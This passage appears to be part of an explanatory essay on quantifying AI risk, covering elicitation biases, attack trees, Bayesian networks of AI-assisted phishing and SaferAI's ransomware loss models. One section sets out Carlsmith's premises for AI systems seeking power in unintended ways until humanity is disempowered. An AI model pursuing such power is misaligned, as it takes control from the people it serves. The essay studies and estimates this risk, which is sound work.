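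The scale can *anchor* an answer, meaning that people stay close to the first number they see. A percentage scale suggests whole numbers between 1 and 99, so someone who means "very unlikely" may say 1% or 2% without having considered 0.001%. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. When journalists asked for her probability that AI would cause human extinction, she said she had to be an optimist and gave about 15%.

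FRI tested how much the question format matters in a separate survey of the public. It first asked 912 college graduates for percentages, and their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI, which put them between the superforecasters and the experts. FRI then gave people from the same sample ten examples of events with known probabilities and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

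| Question | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The same population gave answers almost six orders of magnitude apart. The second method produced an estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2100 that was lower than the chance that a given newborn becomes president.

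The format probably explains part of the difference. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that people generally see a 5% chance as less risky than a 1 in 20 chance. If 0.1% sounds small and 1 in 1,000 sounds worrying, someone who wants to express "possible but very unlikely" will choose a much smaller probability in the second format. But FRI also showed people a list of rare events. When it reran the survey without the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest probability on the new list. Separating the effects of the format and the list would take a survey that gives the same examples as percentages.

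The experiment shows that many people had no stable number in mind, but not whether 2% or 1 in 30 million is closer to the truth. When Karger described the results, FRI hadn't yet repeated the test with experts or superforecasters. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity under the tournament announcement, expected a smaller effect on them, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. Even a tenfold effect would matter, because the two groups' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differ by about that much.

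Wording does affect experts' answers to more familiar questions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a 2016 survey in which researchers asked some AI experts for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. The two questions are logically equivalent but produced different answers on every forecast, so the researchers averaged the results.

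An elicitor can reduce these effects by asking for the same quantity in two formats and showing experts any contradictions between their answers. Stating the probabilities of rare events with a common denominator, such as 3 in 100,000 and 40 in 100,000, also helps because people find it hard to compare "1 in X" figures with different values of X.

### When no seed question resembles the target

Cooke's method assumes that an expert who does well on the seed questions will also do well on the target. This is reasonable when both concern the same subject, such as the spread of ash from two volcanoes. For an AI-assisted epidemic, an analyst could ask about laboratory success rates or future benchmark scores, but answering those questions takes different knowledge from judging how many people want to start an epidemic. Without relevant seed questions, the method still produces exact weights,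 but there is no evidence that they favour the experts who would do best on the target.

Forecasts of rare events are especially hard to check. As Karger told 80,000 Hours, if forecasters give different probabilities for a set of one-in-a-billion events, most likely none of the events will happen and nobody will learn who was right. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* illustrates the problem with two imaginary forecasters. The first always gives the true probability, and the second does the same but gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If they forecast different sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

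The essay's conclusion that such overestimation is undetectable is too strong. The number of questions needed is enormous mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about common events. About 800 would be enough if both answered the same questions and all of these concerned events with a probability below 1%. The rule of three gives a similar answer for a single forecaster. If someone assigns 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happens, 1% was probably too high. But showing that 1 in 10,000 is too high would take about 30,000 events, and a typical elicitation has a dozen or so seed questions. More questions would not answer the essay's other objection, that skill at forecasting elections is no evidence of skill at forecasting AI catastrophes.

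Some methods weight experts without needing questions whose answers are known. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues) gives more weight to people whose answers obey the rules of probability, which can make the pooled estimate more accurate. For example, an expert breaks these rules by putting the chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker at 2% and the chance of any deliberate epidemic at 1%. But an expert's answers can obey the rules and still be wrong by a factor of 1,000. FRI measured how well participants predicted each other's forecasts and found that the best at this gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. Predicting others' forecasts well is a useful sign that someone understands the other side's views, but if everyone shares a bias, the best predictors may share it too.

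When there are no relevant seed questions, weighting experts equally is easier to defend than giving them precise weights based on irrelevant questions. An analyst can also look for seed questions about parts of the problem. Nobody can check a panel's estimate of the yearly probability of a catastrophic cyberattack, but an analyst can score experts' answers about how often employees click on fraudulent links, because records of that exist.

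## Attack trees and Bayesian networks: breaking a path to harm into steps

An analyst who can't estimate the probability of a catastrophe directly can divide the path to it into steps, estimate each step and combine the results. Some steps may have a track record, as clicks on fraudulent links do, even if the whole path has none. Narrow questions also seem easier to answer. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* reports that the cybersecurity experts in SaferAI's workshops found narrower questions easier to reason about.

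### Fault trees, event trees and attack trees

A *fault tree* starts with the event that engineers want to avoid, such as a reactor losing its cooling, and works backwards to the failures that could produce it. An *event tree* starts with a trigger, such as a burst pipe, and works forwards, splitting wherever a safeguard either works or fails, so every route ends in a definite outcome. An *attack tree* is a fault tree for deliberate harm, with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of achieving it underneath. Some analysts draw a fault tree on the left and an event tree on the right, joined at one central event, and call the result a bow-tie.

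In a hypothetical event tree, a company receives 10,000 fraudulent emails a year. Its spam filter misses 5% of them, employees click on 10% of those that arrive, and the company's other defences fail to stop 2% of the intrusions that follow. Multiplying these figures gives one successful intrusion a year. Each percentage applies only to the emails that got past the previous safeguard, so the 10% click rate describes emails that fooled the filter, which may be much more convincing than the average one.

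Working through the steps can change what people worry about. According to SaferAI's post, the 1975 American reactor study known as WASH-1400 found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk of an accident than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on. Four years later, the accident at Three Mile Island developed from such minor events. Critics had attacked the study's probabilities, and the regulator partially rejected its findings in 1979, but its findings about which events to worry about held up better than the probabilities it gave them.

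### AND steps and OR steps

When an attack needs every one of several steps, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. These have to be conditional, meaning that each one assumes that all the earlier steps succeeded:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

When any one of several routes is enough, the attack fails only if all of them fail. If the routes are independent, the probability that at least one works is

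1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success given the earlier ones. All five succeed about 3% of the time. If the attacker has a second, independent route through one of the steps, also with a 50% chance, that step succeeds 75% of the time and the attack's overall chance of success rises by half. The table shows this and some other changes to the same attack.

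| Change to the attack | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5⁵ | 3.1% |
| A second route at one step | 0.5⁴ × 0.75 | 4.7% |
| A second route at every step | 0.75⁵ | 23.7% |
| One step becomes certain | 0.5⁴ | 6.3% |
| Every step rises to 60% | 0.6⁵ | 7.8% |

The last two rows show that a model that raises the probability of every step by ten percentage points helps the attacker more than one that makes a single step certain to succeed. An evaluation that looks for a large gain on one task could therefore miss the more dangerous model. Defenders can halve the total probability by halving the probability of any one step, so they can choose whichever is cheapest. But closing one of two routes at a step lowers the total by only a third.

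*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents SaferAI's nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The steps in these models come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

### What a Bayesian network adds

One cause may affect several steps in a path to harm, which is easy to forget in a simple chain of steps. A Bayesian network shows such causes explicitly. Each uncertain quantity is a *node* with a set of possible states, and an arrow from one node to another means that the probabilities of the second depend on the state of the first. A node with no arrows pointing to it has a single probability distribution over its states. Every other node has a table that gives its probabilities for each combination of states of the nodes that point to it.

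Suppose half the attackers in the five-step example are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half are unskilled and succeed 10% of the time. The average chance of success at each step is still 50%, but the chance of completing all five steps is about 30%, almost ten times the earlier figure, because nearly all the successes come from skilled attackers.

| Step | Chance for an average attacker | Chance given that the earlier steps succeeded | Chance of getting this far |
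|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% | 41% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 37% |
| 4 | 50% | 90% | 33% |
| 5 | 50% | 90% | 30% |

An attacker who has completed four steps is almost certainly skilled, so the correct probability for the fifth is 90%. The formula needs the probability of step five given that the first four succeeded, and an expert who answers "50%" has estimated something else. In a network with a node for skill and an arrow from it to every step, the analyst only has to estimate how each step depends on skill, and the conditional probabilities follow.

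An analyst can also use the network to reason from effects to causes. When the analyst learns the state of one node, Bayes' rule updates the probabilities of the nodes that depend on it and the nodes it depends on. For example, if an attacker of unknown skill completes the first step, the probability that they are skilled rises from 50% to 90%. The analyst can therefore add *evidence nodes*, such as a test result or an incident report, which may not be part of the attack but provide information about the nodes that are.

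### The Berkeley phishing network

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity propose using Bayesian networks to define thresholds for AI models. They start from a typical qualitative threshold, under which a model is too risky if its capabilities change attackers' methods faster than defenders can keep up. They divide this threshold into areas such as reconnaissance, exploit development and social engineering, and use phishing, a kind of social engineering, as a case study. Phishing means sending messages that appear to come from a trusted source in order to get information or access.

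The case study's nodes for the attackers' side include the AI's command of language, how credible the message is and who is sending it. Those for the defenders' side include technical email filtering, the rate at which defences detect attacks and how quickly defenders adapt. The final node is whether an employee opens a malicious email. A node can have more than two states. For example, the node for how far AI has increased the volume of phishing has four.

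Jackson and colleagues then list evidence that could supply the probabilities:

- For realistic messages, they suggest capability tests and attempts by testers to get past a model's refusals.
- For personal targeting, they suggest reports on what attackers are currently doing.
- For the volume of attacks, they suggest historical counts and studies of how many more people AI would enable to attack.
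- For defences, they suggest measuring how much worse filters do against AI-written messages, how quickly organisations contain an attack, and what retraining employees achieves.

Some of these numbers are available. In an experiment by Heiding and colleagues that the paper cites, 54% of recipients clicked on a link in emails from an automated AI system. Emails from human experts did about as well, while 12% of recipients clicked on a link in ordinary phishing emails. The experimenters also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, counted 1,130,393 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020. That rise began before AI chatbots were in wide use, so an analyst can't attribute all of it to them.

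A reduced network, with invented numbers apart from the two click rates, shows how the parts fit together. The analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model can write expert-quality phishing emails. If it can, 60% of the phishing emails sent will be of expert quality. Otherwise 10% will be, all written by skilled humans. The spam filter lets through 40% of expert emails and 20% of crude ones, and employees click on 54% of the expert emails that reach them and 12% of the crude ones. With a capable model, the chance that an email leads to a click is

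0.6 × 0.4 × 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.12 = 13.9%

Without one it is 4.3%, and weighting the two cases by 30% and 70% gives 7.2%. The analyst then adds an evidence node for a test that a capable model passes 90% of the time and an incapable model passes 20% of the time.

| Evidence | Chance that the model is capable | Chance that an email leads to a click |
|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 30% | 7.2% |
| The model passes | 66% | 10.6% |
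| The model fails | 5% | 4.8% |

The analyst can also do a *sensitivity analysis*, changing one input at a time to see which matters most. Before the test, halving the share of expert emails that get past the filter lowers the click rate from 7.2% to 4.5%, while halving the share of crude emails that get past lowers it only to 6.3%.

A node can combine expert opinion with data. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as imaginary data, as the gamma prior does, and using more of it when the expert is more confident. If an expert estimates a 30% click rate and the estimate is given the weight of 20 emails, it counts as 6 clicks in 20. If 100 real emails then get 50 clicks, the estimate becomes 56 in 120, or 47%.

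The paper presents its phishing network as an illustration, and it is better evidence that analysts can draw such a network than that they can estimate the probabilities in it. The paper concludes that no standard method exists for turning the results of AI evaluations into probabilities. My invented 30%, 60% and 90% stand in for the probabilities such a method would produce. The available numbers may also be unreliable because, as the paper points out, companies that sell security products may exaggerate the threat in their reports.

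### Monte Carlo simulation and dependence between steps

The analyst rarely knows the exact probability of a step and has to use a range. If the errors are independent, multiplying all the low ends together, and all the high ends together, gives a range for the whole path that is much too wide. For example, if each of the five steps could have any probability between 20% and 80%, the path's probability would range from 0.03% to 33%, but all five steps are very unlikely to be at the same extreme.

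Monte Carlo simulation deals with this by drawing a random value for each step from its range, multiplying the five values, and repeating the process thousands of times. The spread of the results represents the uncertainty about the total. In this example, 90% of the results lie between roughly 0.5% and 9%, with a median of about 2.3% and a mean of 3.1%. The same procedure works for a Bayesian network with any number of nodes. Jackson and colleagues consider the typical need for historical data a weakness of Monte Carlo methods, but SaferAI runs its simulations on distributions fitted to experts' estimates. The two methods work well together because the network specifies how the quantities depend on each other and the simulation calculates the result.

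Independent draws are a strong assumption, though, because an analyst who has underestimated how much AI helps with one step has probably underestimated the others too. If one draw sets all five probabilities to the same value, the median stays close to 3%, but the mean rises to 7.3% and the 90% range widens to between 0.06% and 27%, even though the ranges for the individual steps are unchanged. An analyst who assumes independence would put the top of the range at about 9%, although the same evidence is compatible with 27%.

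This differs from the example of skilled and unskilled attackers, where the analyst knew the success rates and only the attackers varied. Both kinds of dependence make a long chain more likely to succeed on average, and a model can leave out either one. They also make it less likely that at least one of several alternative routes succeeds. If two routes with a 50% chance each always fail together, an attacker who can try both is no more likely to succeed than one who can try only one.

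Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events. SaferAI models its risk factors as independent and acknowledges this as a limitation. It could link the factors with a *copula*, a function that joins separate distributions and specifies how strongly they move together. But experts would then also have to estimate the strength of each link, and SaferAI's modellers aren't sure that bad estimates would be better than none. An analyst can at least run the simulation once with independent draws and once with fully dependent draws, and report both results.

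### Missing routes

A tree includes only the routes that somebody thought of, and how much a missing route matters depends on where it is. If the analyst overlooks a second way through a step that has a 50% chance, the total is too low by at most a factor of two, because the true chance for that step can't be more than 100%. If the missing route bypasses all the steps, the error has no such limit. A separate path with a 10% chance would raise the five-step total from 3% to 13%, and no amount of work on the five steps would reveal the mistake.

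The phishing network has a gap of this kind. Its final node is an employee opening an email, but Jackson and colleagues expect future campaigns to combine emails with text messages and phone calls, each making the others more believable. An analyst would have to change the network's structure to include them, which is why the researchers say that people who maintain a network need to review its structure regularly as well as its numbers. Many networks also allow a step only to succeed or fail, so they leave out partial successes.

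Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category partly corrects for overlooked routes by giving them some probability. This matters most when a tree produces a very small number, because a total of one in a million means little if there is a 1% chance that the tree is wrong.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who finds one route blocked may look for another, whereas a valve doesn't fail more often because engineers have strengthened the pipe next to it. The best-known dispute about this difference concerns the US Department of Homeland Security's 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment, which compared the risks from 28 biological agents. It used a large event tree in which many of the branches were terrorists' decisions, such as which agent to use. Experts gave probabilities for these decisions, much as an engineer would for a valve failure.

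In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, published a highly critical review. The committee objected to treating the decisions of intelligent adversaries as chance events. It argued that the model should instead work out what terrorists would choose from their goals, their abilities and the defences they face. It also found mathematical and statistical mistakes, and far more detail than the data could support. It advised the department not to rely on the assessment in that form.

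The objection matters most when officials use the model to choose defences. Suppose terrorists choose weapon A 70% of the time, with 1,000 expected deaths per attempt, and weapon B 30% of the time, with 600. The average is 880. A new treatment then cuts the expected deaths from A to 100. If the terrorists' choices stay the same, the average falls to 250, so the treatment seems to save 630 lives per attempt. If everyone who would have used A switches to B, the average is 600 and the treatment saves 280 lives, less than half the estimate from the model with fixed probabilities.

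Real attackers fall somewhere between the two. Aum Shinrikyo turned from biological to chemical weapons only after costly failures, whereas a model of perfectly informed terrorists would have predicted a better first choice. An analyst could let the probability of each choice rise with its expected payoff, without assuming that attackers always pick the best option. A Bayesian network can represent this with an arrow from the defences to the choice of weapon. But its arrows can't form a loop, so if defenders also respond to attackers, the analyst has to repeat the network for successive periods or use game theory.

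Models of AI-enabled cyberattacks have the same problem. A commenter on SaferAI's post argued that if a type of attack became very profitable, the number of attacks would soar, and companies losing a lot of money would then improve their defences. SaferAI agreed that the biggest drawback of its models was probably that they are static. They hold defences constant as AI improves, although defenders use AI too. Some defenders, such as small operators of critical infrastructure, will probably adopt AI more slowly than attackers do, so the size of the error varies by target.

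### Carlsmith's six premises

Analysts also use decomposition when AI systems themselves are the adversary. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that by 2070 humanity permanently loses power to AI systems that seek it in ways nobody intended. He focused on systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion. He divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

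| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems that people use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
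| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the product to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

A reader who rejects the numbers can still use the table to find which steps they disagree with. Someone who expects companies to do most work with specialized tools that don't make plans will lower the second probability. Someone who expects governments to act after smaller accidents will lower the fourth or fifth. Carlsmith considered both possibilities. He gave the fifth premise only 40% because $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from disempowering everyone.

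Small changes in the premises change the total a lot. When he used low and high estimates for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. Six equal probabilities of 61% would give his original 5%, and six of 68% would give 10%. Raising each premise by only seven percentage points therefore doubles the risk, and nobody can estimate the difficulty of controlling future AI systems that precisely.

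### Do long chains push estimates down?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that people who multiply many probabilities tend to get an answer that is too low. His example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for an overall chance of 1.6%. After Trump had passed four of the stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of winning, while prediction markets gave 74%.

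According to Yudkowsky, the main mistake is failing to use conditional probabilities. In a passage quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he suggests that Silver probably judged the later stages using his existing view of Trump, not the view he would have had after seeing Trump succeed in the earlier ones. Giving every attacker a 50% chance at step five is the same mistake. Forecasters can also be reluctant to write down high probabilities. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that the markets' figure implied about an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of getting through the convention after that. Anyone who considers such numbers overconfident can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. If the true probability of each of ten stages is 90% and a cautious forecaster says 80%, the overall estimate is 11% instead of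 35%.

The Silver example is weak evidence of a general bias, since Yudkowsky chose it after Trump had done well, and he accepts that a low initial probability may have been reasonable. The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, so any bias has to come from the numbers people put into it. Carlsmith knew of the objection and replied that an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to happen, and that some events do require many conditions. Decomposition can also push estimates up. An analyst who lists ten independent routes to disaster and gives each one 5%, because 1% seems overconfident, gets a total probability of about 40%.

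To check for the effect, Carlsmith reduced his argument to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. He then restated the argument in terms of the chance that humanity avoids the catastrophe and got about 95%. These checks are weaker than they look, because he already knew his first answer and tried to keep his probabilities consistent. A better test would give the six-premise and three-premise versions to separate groups.

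His estimate also leaves out some routes to the same catastrophe. For example, people might deploy dangerous systems that don't look attractive, and systems that don't fit his definition might still seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. But he also had doubts that would lower the estimate. Detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

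### Asking for the total as well

The commenter on SaferAI's post doubted that breaking a cyberattack into steps improves the estimate. He thought experts who know what an AI model can do would give better estimates if asked directly for the yearly damage, because they would allow for profits, better defences and other effects that the step-by-step model omits. He also objected to counting agreement on narrow questions as an advantage. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree with how the modeller combined the steps, and asking them only about the steps hides that disagreement.

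SaferAI's reply cited *Uncertain Judgements*, a textbook on elicitation that refers to three studies from 1988 to 1996 as evidence that detailed questions produce better estimates. SaferAI admitted that the studies are old and may not apply to its kind of model. It also argued that experts who give a single total may each be imagining a different scenario, so their disagreement is hard to interpret, and that a total doesn't show which step contributes most to the risk.

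Estimating each step is more useful for deciding what to defend, while a direct estimate of the total can reveal that the steps leave something out. If the steps imply $50 million of damage a year and the same experts expect $500 million, either the experts are wrong or the model is missing a route to harm, a dependence between steps or a reaction by attackers. SaferAI wants to collect both kinds of estimate and use the totals to find unrealistic parts of its models, but hasn't had the time or money to pay cybersecurity experts to provide them.

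## From benchmark scores to yearly cyber losses

Jackson and colleagues found no standard method for turning AI test results into the probabilities that a Bayesian network needs. SaferAI has tried to build one for cyberattacks by asking experts how often an attack would succeed, or how many criminals would attempt it, if the criminals had an AI model that could pass certain tests. Once experts have answered this for every part of a risk model, researchers can calculate expected yearly losses for each level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues hope this will eventually support claims such as "if a model scores above this level, we can be 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year".

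### One benchmark and one step

SaferAI first tried the idea on a single step of an attack. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a criminal group that has fooled someone at a large American company with a targeted phishing email and now has to create and install malware. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated a 25% chance of success at this step without AI. The experts estimated how much an AI model would raise that chance.

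The researchers judged the AI model by its results on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. Cybench lists how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, which gives a rough ranking of difficulty. The researchers picked five puzzles with record times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked experts for the probability that the group would succeed if this were the hardest puzzle its AI model could solve. The experts had 15 minutes per puzzle to read about it, give an estimate, discuss it and revise.

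The experts thought the models of the time would raise the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The second range is wide mostly because the experts worked in two groups that reached different conclusions. For a model able to solve a puzzle with a record time of about four hours, the three experts who answered in one group gave 55% to 60%, and the two in the other group both gave 33%. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a strong model would help them a lot. The second group thought that competition puzzles are neat and isolated, while real malware development involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. If everything else in the risk model stayed the same, the first group's answers would multiply expected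 losses by about 2.3 and the second group's by about 1.3.

Discussion probably widened the gap between the groups. The three experts in the first group gave estimates from 40% to 60% for the four-hour puzzle before discussing it, and then the expert with the lowest estimate raised it to 55%. The sample was also small, since only seven of the 20 experts SaferAI invited gave estimates for every puzzle, and the researchers removed the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question. Some participants said that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty tempted them to raise their estimate each time.

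More difficult puzzles aren't always more relevant, though. In the first group, the three experts who rated both puzzles gave a lower average rating to one with a record time of two hours than to one with a record time of 42 minutes. One of them explained that the longer puzzle was more tedious than creative. Because the experts disagree about what solving these puzzles proves, Murray and colleagues conclude that building more like them won't help, and recommend tests that measure a step more directly, such as uplift studies.

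### Nine scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* extends the method to nine complete attacks. The researchers first sorted attacks by attacker, target and method. They classified attackers on an existing five-level scale, from amateurs with a budget of up to $1,000 to the best cyber units of leading states. They took the targets from American and British lists of critical sectors and adapted the methods from a study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They kept combinations that were realistic and had happened often, and dropped near-duplicates.

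| | Attacker | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lone amateur | Smaller businesses and regional banks | Phishing and invoice fraud |
| 2 | One to three criminals | Smaller organisations with sensitive data | Data theft and extortion using bought passwords |
| 3 | One to three criminals | Smaller businesses | Phishing for passwords to sell |
| 4 | Group of about ten | Banks, shops and internet companies | Flooding a service with traffic |
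| 5 | Group of about ten | Smaller businesses | Ransomware |
| 6 | Group of about ten | Large companies | Ransomware |
| 7 | State-level team | Regional power company | Sabotage |
| 8 | State-level team | Major power company | Sabotage |
| 9 | Top unit of a leading state | Defence contractor | Espionage |

Ransomware is malware that locks a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment. The two ransomware scenarios, like the two sabotage scenarios, differ mainly in the size of the target. The researchers paired the scenarios to see whether AI lets the same attackers attack larger and better-defended victims.

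They also kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. This is sensible for studying AI's effects, but it means the share of the nine scenarios in which risk rises is not an estimate of the share of cybercrime that AI makes worse.

Each scenario is narrow. The fifth covers only groups of about ten people who break into companies with $10 million to $50 million in revenue through a flaw in software exposed to the internet, and who both steal and lock the companies' data. But a company deciding whether to release a model wants to know the effect on all cybercrime, and SaferAI says covering a larger share of it with the same accuracy would take many more risk models.

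### A baseline made of rough fractions

Each risk model has the four factors from the first section: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success. The published baseline for the fifth scenario shows how much guesswork goes into them. To estimate the number of attackers, the researchers started with about 700 groups and individuals who carry out attacks using ransomware that they rent from its developers. They then narrowed this down:

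1. About a third are groups of around ten people, which they rounded to 200.
2. About 40% of those attack companies of the right size, leaving 80.
3. About 40% of those both steal and lock data, leaving 32.
4. About 29% of those get in through a software flaw, leaving roughly 10.

The evidence for some of these fractions is weak. Industry reports' estimates of the share of ransomware attacks that involve data theft range from 30% to 96%. The researchers got a range of 1 to 40 groups by using lower or higher figures for the first three fractions.

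To estimate the number of attempts, they assumed that an average attack takes one person about five days and that six of the ten members work on attacks. That would allow six attacks a week, which they halved because a small group would struggle to manage so many. The result is about 150 a year, which they call the realistic limit. Data on past attacks pointed to 350, so they chose 200 as the most likely number, even though it exceeds their own limit, with a range of 75 to 500.

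The definition of an attempt matters even more. One source counted 493 million ransomware attempts worldwide in 2022, or about 160,000 for each of the roughly 3,000 people involved. The researchers estimated that each person carries out only three or four successful attacks a year. The 493 million probably includes every scan or phishing email. SaferAI counts an attempt only when a group tries to break into a target it has selected.

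The baseline gives attackers a 50% to 80% chance of success at each of five technical steps and a 30% chance that the victim pays. Multiplying these gives each attempt about a 3% chance of ending in a paid ransom. With 10 groups making 200 attempts each per year, about 65 ransoms are paid annually.

The baseline is meant to describe a world in which AI doesn't help criminals, which SaferAI defines as one where AI can't solve even the easiest task in the study. Most of the data is from the two or three years before the study. To support the assumption that AI didn't help criminals in that period, the researchers note that GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024. But that is still five puzzles, so the baseline may already include a little help from AI, which would make the estimated uplift too small.

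### From a score to the hardest task

SaferAI calls a measurement that gives evidence about part of a risk model a *key risk indicator*. Its researchers searched more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks for ones that were credible, realistic, objectively scored, too hard for current models to complete, and easy to rank by difficulty. They chose Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench consists of real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. It doesn't record how long people took to solve its tasks, so the researchers had a language model rank the tasks by difficulty in four different ways and combined the rankings.

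Both benchmarks test technical skill, and neither measures how well a model writes a convincing email or negotiates a ransom. The researchers used them for those parts of the attacks because they had nothing better, and they acknowledge this as a limitation.

The experts' answers are about the hardest task a model can solve, so the researchers had to convert each benchmark result into a single task. This is awkward because models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result they knew of was from an OpenAI agent that had solved the tasks ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding the 15th would exceed 113, so the researchers treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had actually solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones. An expert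 who knew this might have given a higher or lower estimate than for an agent that had solved the 14 easiest.

The method also gives the same estimate to every model that can solve the hardest task, even if some are stronger than others. SaferAI calculated results for "state of the art" models as of October 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and for a hypothetical "saturated" model that solves the hardest tasks in both benchmarks. AI models have improved a lot since then, so the saturated results are probably the better guide to the strongest models of 2026.

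### Fifty estimates from each expert

SaferAI used human experts to estimate AI's effect in only one scenario, the fifth, which covers ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They followed the IDEA protocol, with superforecasters leading the discussion. Each expert made 50 estimates per round, one for each pairing of the model's ten quantities with five benchmark tasks. The process took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. To save effort, the researchers didn't ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI.

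The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the ransom, than about probabilities. For quantities, their disagreement also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. If a step already succeeds 70% of the time, AI can multiply its success rate by at most about 1.4, but an expert can predict ten times as many attackers.

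The discussion revealed more substantial reasons for disagreement too:

- **Number of attackers.** Some experts thought that AI would allow new groups to start. Others replied that the main obstacle isn't technical, because ransomware developers want partners they can trust. One large operation required a deposit of one bitcoin.
- **Number of attempts.** AI could do much of the slow technical work, but groups might not want to attack more often if it attracted the police.
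- **Getting paid.** The experts weren't sure that a model that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating. One argument was that these skills used to improve together, but that newer training methods can produce models that are excellent at technical work and not much better at writing.

The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as they should if they take their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation varied across experts from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was only a third of the baseline without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline.

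For the other eight scenarios, language models estimated the effect of AI. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented roles, such as malware analyst and network defender, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. In the scenario that both humans and language models estimated, the two sets of probabilities were similar, but the language models' estimates of the increases in the quantities were much smaller.

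### Combining the estimates

The researchers convert each answer into a probability distribution so that a computer can simulate the attack. For probabilities, they use a *beta distribution*, which stays between 0 and 1 and can be skewed in either direction. If an expert's best guess is 30% and they are 90% sure that the true value is between about 12% and 59%, the matching beta distribution has a mean of 34%. The mean is higher than the best guess because the distribution extends further above 30% than below it.

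Quantities have no natural upper limit, so the researchers use a *PERT distribution*, which is a beta distribution stretched between a minimum a and a maximum b. With the most likely value m, its mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6

They treat an expert's best guess as m and choose a and b so that the right share of the distribution falls within the expert's range.

Multiplying best guesses gives the wrong answer when the distributions are lopsided. In the ransomware baseline, the best guesses of 10 groups and 200 attempts per group give 2,000 attacks a year. Treating the ends of the ranges as absolute limits gives means of 13.5 groups and 229 attempts per group, or about 3,100 attacks a year.

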